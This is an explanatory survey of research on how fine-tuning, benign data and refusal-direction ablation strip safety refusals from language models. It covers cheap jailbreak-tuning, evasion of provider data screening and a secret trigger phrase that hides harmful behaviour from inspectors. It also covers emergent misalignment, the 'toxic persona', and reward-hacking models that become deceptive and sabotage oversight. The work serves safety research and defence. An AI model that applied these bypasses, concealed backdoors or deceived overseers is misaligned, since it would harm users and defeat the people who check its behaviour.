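In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) fine-tuned 15 open-weight models on a single prompt, which asked for a piece of fake news and did not mention violence or crime. The models had between 7 and 20 billion weights and came from six families: OpenAI's gpt-oss, smaller models based on DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral and Alibaba's Qwen.

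The training involved more than "a single prompt" suggests. In the 2023 experiments, researchers gave the model examples of what to write. Here, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and a second model rewarded those that complied most fully. One prompt was enough because the model produced its own examples and the second model judged them. As Microsoft explains, developers normally use this technique to make models better behaved, but the researchers rewarded the opposite behaviour.

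Before the training, the largest of the 15 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, complied with 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of unwanted request. Afterward it complied with 93%, and with at least 60% in every category. Its average score on six tests of general ability stayed about the same, though it became worse at following detailed instructions.

To compare methods across all 15 models, Russinovich and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful requests that succeeded by the share of general ability the model kept. Training on the single prompt scored 79% on this measure, almost as high as the 81% from training on a large set of harmful prompts. Two older methods, which edit a model's weights directly, scored 69% and 58%.

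The effect spread less in a model that generates pictures. The researchers trained a version of Stable Diffusion on 200 sexual prompts, and its rate of harmful images for such prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. This may be because a language model is already capable of answering most harmful requests, while an image model may never have learned to draw some of what users request.

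These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show that one prompt would be enough for a frontier model. Safety training reduces harmful output in many products, and Microsoft doesn't conclude that it is useless. The company advises anyone who fine-tunes a model to test its safety again afterwards, as well as its abilities.

### The experiments side by side

| Year | Model | Training data | Cost or computing time | Outcome |
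|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | Under $0.20 | Fully harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 10 harmful examples | Five adjustments to the weights | Fully harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50% |
| 2023 | Eight open-weight models, 7 to 13 billion weights | 100 harmful examples | About one GPU hour | Forbidden answers rose from at most 25.5% to at least 98% |
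| 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | – | Under $200 | Refusals fell to about 1% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | Under $245, including preparing the data | Harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9% |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion weights | – | Under $0.50 and under $2.50 | Safety training removed |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model based on DeepSeek R1 | 100 to 5,000 harmful examples | – | StrongREJECT score rose from at most 0.06 to over 0.8 |
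| 2025 | GPT-4.1 and other hosted models | 100 harmful examples | About $50 per job | StrongREJECT score reached 0.8 or more with the strongest method |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | One prompt, with answers written by the model | – | Compliance on Sorry-Bench rose from 13% to 93% |

The studies measured outcomes differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top score, while Zhan and colleagues also counted answers that complied but advised against the act. Qi and colleagues' figure of 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo might therefore have been higher by Zhan and colleagues' standard. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, which shows whether a model answered but not whether the answer was useful.

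Microsoft's results depended heavily on the test used. The same altered gpt-oss-20b that complied with 93% of Sorry-Bench requests succeeded on only 46% of those in StrongREJECT, which also judges how specific and convincing the answers are. One of the older weight-editing methods reached 98% on another common test but only 18% on StrongREJECT. Many of the answers behind the highest percentages in the table may therefore have been vague. Microsoft's 46% isn't directly comparable with FAR.AI's 0.8, because Microsoft counted successful answers while FAR.AI averaged the answers' scores.

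The costs aren't comparable either. The 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo covers only the training, while the $245 for GPT-4 includes preparing the data. None of the figures includes the time researchers spent working out what to do. The fall from $200 to $2.50 is more informative because both figures are for Llama models of the same size, though the $200 is an overall budget and the $2.50 is the price of a single run.

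Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that studies across fine-tuning research assume different attackers and use different measures. When they tested several attacks under the same conditions, the results depended heavily on the model, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. Some weight-editing attacks that had worked on older models had much less effect on recent ones. We therefore can't assume that ten examples, or one prompt, will be enough for every model.

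Even so, every experiment in the table removed most of the refusals for at most a few hundred dollars, using different models, methods and tests. It is much less clear from these measures how useful the answers were. Even StrongREJECT can't measure whether an answer is correct, as FAR.AI acknowledges.

### What can a provider stop?

A company that sells fine-tuning sees the customer's data before training starts, so it can reject harmful examples. In 2023, OpenAI's screening stopped none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, and its public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the requests in them. GPT-4 classified all 100 as harmful when the researchers tested it, so OpenAI already had a model that could identify them.

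Screening soon improved. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) found that OpenAI blocked openly harmful data for GPT-4, but that harmless data got through and still weakened the model's safeguards. Zhan and colleagues reported that, after they disclosed their attack, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts but still accepted their training examples. By 2025, OpenAI was screening training data, as was Amazon's Bedrock service, which FAR.AI used to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku. FAR.AI got past both screens by hiding harmful examples among harmless ones. Google's Vertex AI service didn't screen the data at all.

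Fine-tuning examples can remove refusals without looking harmful, so better screening can't solve the whole problem. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of fully harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Neither OpenAI's tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten.

A provider can also add examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers 23% of the time instead of 91.8%. This was still more than ten times the original rate of 1.8%.

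Another check is to test the model after training, but a determined customer can prepare for this. In a further experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. The model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase, which might well have satisfied an inspector, and to 63.3% of the same requests with the phrase added.

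A filter on the model's answers avoids this difficulty, because it works however the customer has changed the weights. FAR.AI thought even a simple filter would have stopped its February 2025 attacks on the hosted models, and accused developers of barely trying. Attackers might still get past such a filter, but they would need more skill.

None of these measures works on downloaded weights, because whoever trains the model chooses the data and can skip the tests and filters. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model's licence could require safety checks before anyone releases an altered version, but they admit that such terms are hard to enforce against someone who means to break them.

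*Jailbreak-Tuning* argues that releasing any model that people can fine-tune amounts to releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will do anything it is asked. This is a sensible assumption for open-weight models but too strong for hosted ones, because a provider can filter the fine-tuned model's answers, close the customer's account or shut the model down. The experiments show that providers used these powers poorly.

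### Who still sells fine-tuning?

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and set January 2027 as the end date for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, from 2 July 2026 organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs.

The remaining customers can fine-tune only a few models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a user complained that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for the reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI had already announced in April that it would shut down o4-mini and the smallest version of GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions, on 23 October 2026. That would leave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which were released in April 2025 and are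 far behind the company's best models.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the decision. It considers fine-tuning less necessary now that its newer models are more capable (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The decision closes a route that researchers had used repeatedly to remove its models' refusals. A provider can also completely undo such changes by shutting down the altered models it hosts. OpenAI's October shutdown list included all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models that researchers had altered in 2023, though anyone who kept an altered copy of Llama 2 from that year can still run it.

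OpenAI's rivals don't have to follow its example. In mid-2025, Google offered fine-tuning for several Gemini models, up to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Amazon offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in March 2024. Both companies may have changed their models and checks since then, so FAR.AI's results only show how those services performed in 2025.

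## Can harmless or narrow training data make a model harmful?

Most people fine-tune a model for ordinary tasks, such as answering customers in the right tone or summarising legal documents, and don't want to remove its refusals. But even harmless training data can weaken refusals, and training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

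The weakening of safeguards by benign fine-tuning is a different problem from emergent misalignment. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, and the person doing it does not intend to weaken safeguards. Afterwards, the model may be more willing to help someone who asks for malware. A model with emergent misalignment may recommend a crime to someone who only wanted to know how to make money.

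### Ordinary datasets, weaker refusals

The 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues removed refusals with ten harmful examples also tested harmless data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They also trained Llama 2 on a collection that teaches a model to discuss pictures. After each model had gone through the data once, they tested it on their 330 prohibited requests.

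| Model | Harmless training data | Fully harmful answers before | Fully harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Questions about pictures | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. The damage was much smaller than with openly harmful examples. In both models and with every dataset, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals of other requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well.

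They offer two possible reasons for the overall decline. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may work against its habit of refusing.

Training on a company's own records can have the same effect as training on general collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open chat models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service's customer support. Before this training, the models gave a strong refusal to an average of 42.6% of the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench; afterwards, the average was below 10%. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal information, so companies have a reason besides privacy to remove it.

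### A hundred models, and no consistent direction

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more or less safe, which is harder for a company to plan for than a consistent weakening of refusals. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and compared open models with fine-tuned versions of them. Measured safety often changed substantially, in both directions, and the same model frequently improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

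Khan and colleagues criticise regulators and companies that test only the original model and assume the result holds for everything built on it. Their findings support this criticism whether a particular model got better or worse, because the original test couldn't have predicted either change.

Medical fine-tuning also has mixed effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that it brought no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

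*SafeTune* (2026) found that fine-tuned models refused less than the originals in 15 of 16 combinations of a model and a subject, such as mathematics, law or code. This need not contradict the picture above, because *SafeTune* averages seven tests of refusal into one score, which hides any disagreement between them. Khan and colleagues could see such disagreement because they compared the results of different tests.

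### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Two datasets can seem equally harmless to a content filter and still have very different effects on a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the effect depends on how far the training answers differ from those the model would have given on its own. For example, models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording resembles something dangerous. Training a model on normal answers to these requests teaches it to answer them, but it may then also answer requests it was right to refuse.

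To test this, the researchers rewrote ordinary requests so that a model was more likely to refuse them, and paired the rewritten requests with the original harmless answers. A safety classifier flagged none of the resulting examples. They trained three open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and had another model score the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard test, average scores were 1.00 to 1.13 for models trained on the ordinary requests, 2.08 to 2.82 for those trained on the rewritten requests, and 4.59 to 4.74 for those trained on openly harmful data.

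In a further experiment, the researchers kept the answers identical and varied only how strongly the requests provoked a refusal. They wrote four versions of 100 requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the respective versions. After training on each version separately, its average harmfulness was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Harmfulness rose with the refusal rate, which supports their explanation, although they trained only one model on each version.

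Training on harmless requests that the model initially refused was not always enough to make it comply with harmful ones. In another test, Wang, Hu and colleagues added alarming words to harmless requests, either together at the end or scattered through the text. The model initially refused more than 90% of the requests in both cases. After training, it complied with 5% of harmful requests if the words had always been at the end, and 69% if they had been scattered. They think the model could learn to ignore words in a predictable place and keep its general tendency to refuse, but could not do this when the words were scattered.

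An earlier experiment fits this account. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, paired with answers the model had written itself. This harmed the model's safety far less than training on the datasets' original answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before. Training on its own answers required hardly any change in its behaviour, so there was little to carry over to harmful requests.

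Few companies would collect a thousand harmless requests that a model tends to refuse, but a pharmacy whose customers ask about overdoses or a security company whose staff discuss malware might come close. Adding ordinary examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers mixed 1,000 rewritten requests with up to 2,000 ordinary ones, average harmfulness fell from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43, depending on the mixture. They also cannot yet tell by inspecting an arbitrary dataset whether it offers the model a harmless shortcut.

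They found almost no effect from ordinary data, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results, where training on Alpaca raised Llama 2's rate of fully harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. They used newer models, a cleaned version of Alpaca and different harmful requests, and any of these could explain the gap. How researchers score the answers also matters a great deal.

### How much depends on the test?

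Fraser and colleagues tested whether safety scores, here the share of harmful requests a model fulfils, are repeatable. They produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the French company Mistral. Both models fulfilled substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning on each standard dataset. The size of the increase varied, however, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. One Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests after one training run and 82% after another that differed only in these choices.

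Even the same trained model got different scores when it was tested repeatedly, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. A researcher who trained one model with a protective technique and one without could easily mistake a chance improvement in scores for evidence that the technique worked.

Fraser and colleagues also found that a model could technically comply with a request for hate speech by writing something almost harmless. Fine-tuning made Mistral's answers to these requests more toxic on average. The Llama model complied more often, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less.

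*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* raised more serious doubts in June 2026. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four models on tasks with answers they could check, including school science questions that required a single letter, such as C, as the answer. Some of the models then also gave a single letter when asked for help with something harmful. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

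By this measure, the share of harmful answers from a Qwen model with 8 billion weights rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on the science questions. A smaller Qwen model's share rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The models had become worse at conversation, but much of the apparent increase in harm was probably classifier error, since a single-letter answer doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

On most tasks, harmful answers became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common again. By the fifth pass, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start. The smaller Qwen model, which had begun with a high rate of harmful answers, had become safer. Only a Llama model with 1 billion weights was more harmful on average than at the start. A company would normally choose one of the later versions, because they were the most accurate at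 the task.

Fraser and colleagues had seen no such recovery. Their models' scores stayed high or kept rising over five passes. This may be partly because they counted fulfilled requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful content. When the later study applied both measures to the same small Llama model, the model produced less harmful content after the fifth pass than after the first, but fulfilled more requests. The choice of questions could also reverse a result. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on Sorry-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

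Some of the damage comes from the training settings. Qi and colleagues found that refusals generally weakened more when training made larger adjustments to the weights at each step or used smaller batches of examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) suggests smaller adjustments as a simple protection. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem often comes from poor settings rather than from an unavoidable conflict between learning a task and staying safe.

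### What Korean readers saw

Having people read the answers without knowing which model wrote them is the most direct way to find out how much of the effect is real. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) did this in *Lost in Refusal* for Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, and tested it on harmful requests.

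A safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's. The rate rose by 4.4 percentage points in Chinese, and the researchers detected no change in English. Removing the Korean examples from the training data did not detectably change the Korean result. A company that trained and tested only in English could therefore miss damage in a language its customers use.

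Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read a selection of the answers. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, with increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with the classifier's 14.1 for the same training run. One of the study's authors also read two sets of answers and marked more as unsafe after fine-tuning in both, but the numbers were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

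A bias in the classifier helps explain the gap. After fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions, apparently because of something in the new style of answering. If the bias affected answers to harmful requests equally, the true increase across all the training runs would be about 7.2 points instead of 12.7.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also checked whether training had simply damaged the model. Its average score for following instructions fell from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7. But random changes to the weights, of the same size as those from training, produced no detectable rise in unsafe answers. In a separate experiment, they trained Tiny Aya to summarise news. It got better at summarising, but the classifier still flagged 4.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers to harmful requests.

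For one small model in one language, a human check confirmed roughly 40% to 75% of the measured damage. On a second model, Granite, only two of the four readers detected any increase. Benign fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, but an automatic score may greatly exaggerate the loss, and some models show no clear loss or even improve.

### From insecure code to robbing banks

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

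In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They used 44 questions that gave a model an opportunity to misbehave without asking it to do anything clearly harmful. One invited it to imagine ruling the world, and others came from someone who was bored or had a hangover. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power didn't count by itself. They also read samples of the answers that scored high for misalignment to check that most were really misaligned.

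They then replaced the bad code with bad advice in eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote thousands of questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, whatever the subject. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to someone who needed money quickly.

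The models trained on correct answers in the same subjects showed no such effect, so something about giving people wrong answers led to the wider change, rather than fine-tuning itself or an unusual subject.

Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Models trained on the absurd advice were more likely to give satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned. Bad code produced less misalignment than bad advice, possibly because models trained on it tended to answer unrelated questions with code.

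The effect also appeared when the researchers didn't supply any bad answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate responses. The reward is a number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written examples. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment must be easy to produce through training, perhaps because the model already contains something close to it.

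### The "toxic persona"

According to OpenAI, a model already has the ability to write like different kinds of people, which it learns in pre-training from text by novelists, doctors, criminals and everyone else. Someone who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is probably unkind in other ways too, so training a model to write such advice may make it more likely to write like that sort of person about everything.

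Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this idea with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. Researchers can sometimes work out what a feature represents. The team compared GPT-4o's features before and after bad training, took the 1,000 out of 2.1 million that looked most promising, and strengthened each one. They narrowed these down to the ten with the strongest control over misalignment.

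They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, including models trained on quite different subjects. The rise in its activity distinguished the misaligned models from the others, and sometimes appeared before the 44 questions revealed a problem.

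The researchers chose these features because they increased misalignment, so that effect is unsurprising. The fact that the same feature worked across so many models is better evidence. The written reasoning of o3-mini supports the same conclusion. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After it was rewarded for insecure code or wrong advice, the model sometimes mentioned another character instead, such as a "bad boy persona".

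One persona can't explain everything, because misaligned models behave worse on some questions than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. The outcome therefore seems to depend partly on what the model already associated with each question. They also found that training shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training examples and the unrelated test questions, which helps explain how narrow training affects answers to unrelated questions.

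Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better. They found no convincing example. Careful training settings seem to reduce the loss of refusals, but there is less reason to expect them to prevent emergent misalignment.

### Where the effect is weak or absent

The strongest results come from artificial data in which every answer is wrong. When OpenAI's researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, the degree of misalignment depended on the share that was incorrect. With natural data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. An ordinary company's imperfect records are therefore much less likely to make a model broadly misaligned than the strongest results suggest.

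The researchers found another exception in models that had learned to game their rewards on real programming tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Someone who tested them only with questions about ruling the world might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. After training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the researchers fine-tuned it again on good examples, and 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment completely on their test. The good examples didn't need to be about the same subject or about ethical behaviour. This fits the idea that bad training mostly changes which character the model adopts, since completely relearning right and wrong would presumably take more than 200 examples.

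### A missing refusal and a bad suggestion

A model can lack refusals without being malicious towards most users. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o to answer every request, leaving refusals out of its training data. On the 44 questions, this model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. One of these was serious, because the model sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. But it did not show the general malice of the models trained on bad advice.

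After training on the same bad advice, the helpful-only model and the ordinary GPT-4o were about equally misaligned, so refusals hadn't protected the ordinary model. This makes sense because models refuse bad requests, and the person who needed money hadn't made one. With reinforcement learning, however, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became more misaligned than the safety-trained version, so safety training may offer some protection in that case.

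The two problems also need different tests. A list of harmful requests can show whether a model has stopped refusing them, but it may miss emergent misalignment because it doesn't test whether the model gives harmful answers to harmless requests.

### Fine-tuning in good faith

A company with a harmless dataset should compare its fine-tuned model with the original in every language its customers use. The classifier's mistakes in Korean show why the company also needs to test with harmless questions and have people read some of the answers. Testing several training runs would help distinguish a real change from chance, though a small business may not be able to afford this.

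Adding examples of refusals to harmless training data also helps, but only up to a point. When Qi and colleagues added 250 refusals to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 refusals, it was 22.1%, about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of 47 refusals that Tiny Aya had written itself. This reduced the damage in Korean more than SafeGrad, a method that adjusts the training process, which had cut the increase from 12.7 points to 4.4. But the added refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

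Other repairs can make the model worse at its job. SafeLoRA corrects changes to the weights that stray too far from the direction of the original safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that on mathematics it could reduce the larger Llama model's harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% while lowering accuracy by less than one point. On science questions, the most accurate version with SafeLoRA was four points less accurate than the one without it and gave more harmful answers (6.7% instead of 3.6%). A company has to test such a method on its own task to know whether it is worth using.

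Emergent misalignment is a reason to check the training answers themselves. For example, a company that trains a model on old customer emails should check whether the advice in them was right. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones and are harder to spot. The company should also ask the trained model ordinary, open-ended questions, including some from users who sound vulnerable. If the answers are harmful, training on a few hundred good examples may repair the model, and the company can then look for the bad examples that caused the problem.

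Both problems can arise without anyone acting in bad faith, which makes responsibility hard to assign. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring company that fine-tunes a model for schoolchildren and relies on the original model being safe. If the fine-tuned model then harms a pupil, the original developer can say that the company changed it. In 2023 the researchers thought it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under existing law, and they advised such a company to invest as much in safety as the original developer had.

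## Why is trained behaviour so easy to undo?

Fine-tuning on a few examples can remove a model's refusals while leaving nearly all of its knowledge intact. A good explanation has to account for both facts.

Researchers have looked for the cause in the opening words of a response, in a pattern of internal activity, and in the size of the original training data. There is also a theorem about prompts that covers jailbreaks.

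### The first few words

Meta's Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes these openings. The rest of the refusal follows because text that starts with "I cannot" rarely goes on to give instructions.

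The researchers tested the idea on base models, which have had no post-training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When they made every response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. So a model with no safety training can look almost safe if someone supplies the first few words of its responses.

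To find out where safety training acts, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version, one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written. At each position they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and compared the models' probabilities for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

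Here $p(v)$ is the chat model's probability for the token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose only two words are possible at the start of the answer. The base model gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%, while the chat model gives them 1% and 99%. The divergence is then about 2.2. If, further into the answer, the base model gives two possible words 60% and 40% and the chat model gives them 65% and 35%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

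For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Llama 2 chat went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

The usual training methods make this likely. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because it would be unnatural to write half a recipe for poison and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training cannot penalise what would come next.

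Shallow safety training also helps explain why fine-tuning works so fast. Training adjusts the weights most where the model's predictions are worst. A model that refuses gives a very low probability to the first words of a harmful answer but predicts the rest fairly well, so training on harmful examples mostly changes how its answers begin. In one run with 100 examples, two adjustments to Llama 2's weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4%. Four raised it to 76.4%, and six to 87.9%.

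If this account is right, deeper safety training should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat on 256 examples of responses that start harmfully, then break off and refuse, along with ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer then worked less than 5% of the time, and a jailbreak that adds a computer-optimised string to the request worked on 18% of requests, down from 37%. The model's ordinary answers became slightly worse. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a method that trains models in stages. This method suppressed unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 of a response 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference tuning did, and the models were better at resisting supplied openings.

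Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the more deeply trained Llama 2, although less completely in several cases, so shallow training can't be the only reason refusals are easy to remove. The divergence between a chat model and its base version is also an imperfect measure of safety training, because it reflects other changes too, such as learning to follow instructions.

A model can also continue to detect that an answer is harmful after it has started writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the model's internal activity there. The later the marker came, the more clearly that activity distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. So safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, even though the model can still detect harm much later in it.

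### One direction among thousands

As a model processes text, its weights stay fixed, but it computes lists of numbers, called activations, that change with every token. In a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion weights, each list has 5,120 numbers, so it can represent a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. A direction in that space is one way for the numbers to change together.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones.

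An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows what this does. Suppose the harmless instructions average (1, 1) and the harmful ones (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives an arrow of length 1 in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a point's numbers by the matching numbers in this arrow and adding the results gives how far the point lies along the direction. For the harmful average, that is 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. Removing this part means subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.84, 5.12), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). The harmless average lies 1.4 along the direction, and removing that part also leaves (0.16, −0.12).

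The two averages are now the same, so later parts of the model can no longer use the difference between them to trigger a refusal. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average has the opposite effect, because it moves that average exactly to the harmful one. Removing a direction destroys half of the information when there are only two numbers, but very little when there are 5,120.

Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

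The researchers could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights and required no examples of harmful answers. After the edit, the largest Llama 3 model's score on a broad knowledge test went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its mathematics score went from 91.2% to 90.8%. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell more consistently across models, perhaps because its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

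Some of Arditi and colleagues' results suggest that refusals have other sources too. The edited Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights complied with 79.9% of one set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its standard one. The researchers also don't know what the direction represents. They named it for its effect, and it could stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

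In 2025, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many more directions with the same effect. They found them by training, adjusting each direction until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ordinary answers stayed the same. These directions form cones. The directions in a three-dimensional cone are like arrows pointing from the corner of a room into the room, each a mixture of the three edges that meet there. In a refusal cone, every such mixture affects refusal. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

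These could all reflect one mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that work independently. In one test, removing one direction weakened another even though the two were at right angles, because later layers of the model mix them. The researchers therefore searched for directions whose removal left the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together got past refusals more often than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction. However, the researchers had trained every direction towards the same target answers, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they appear.

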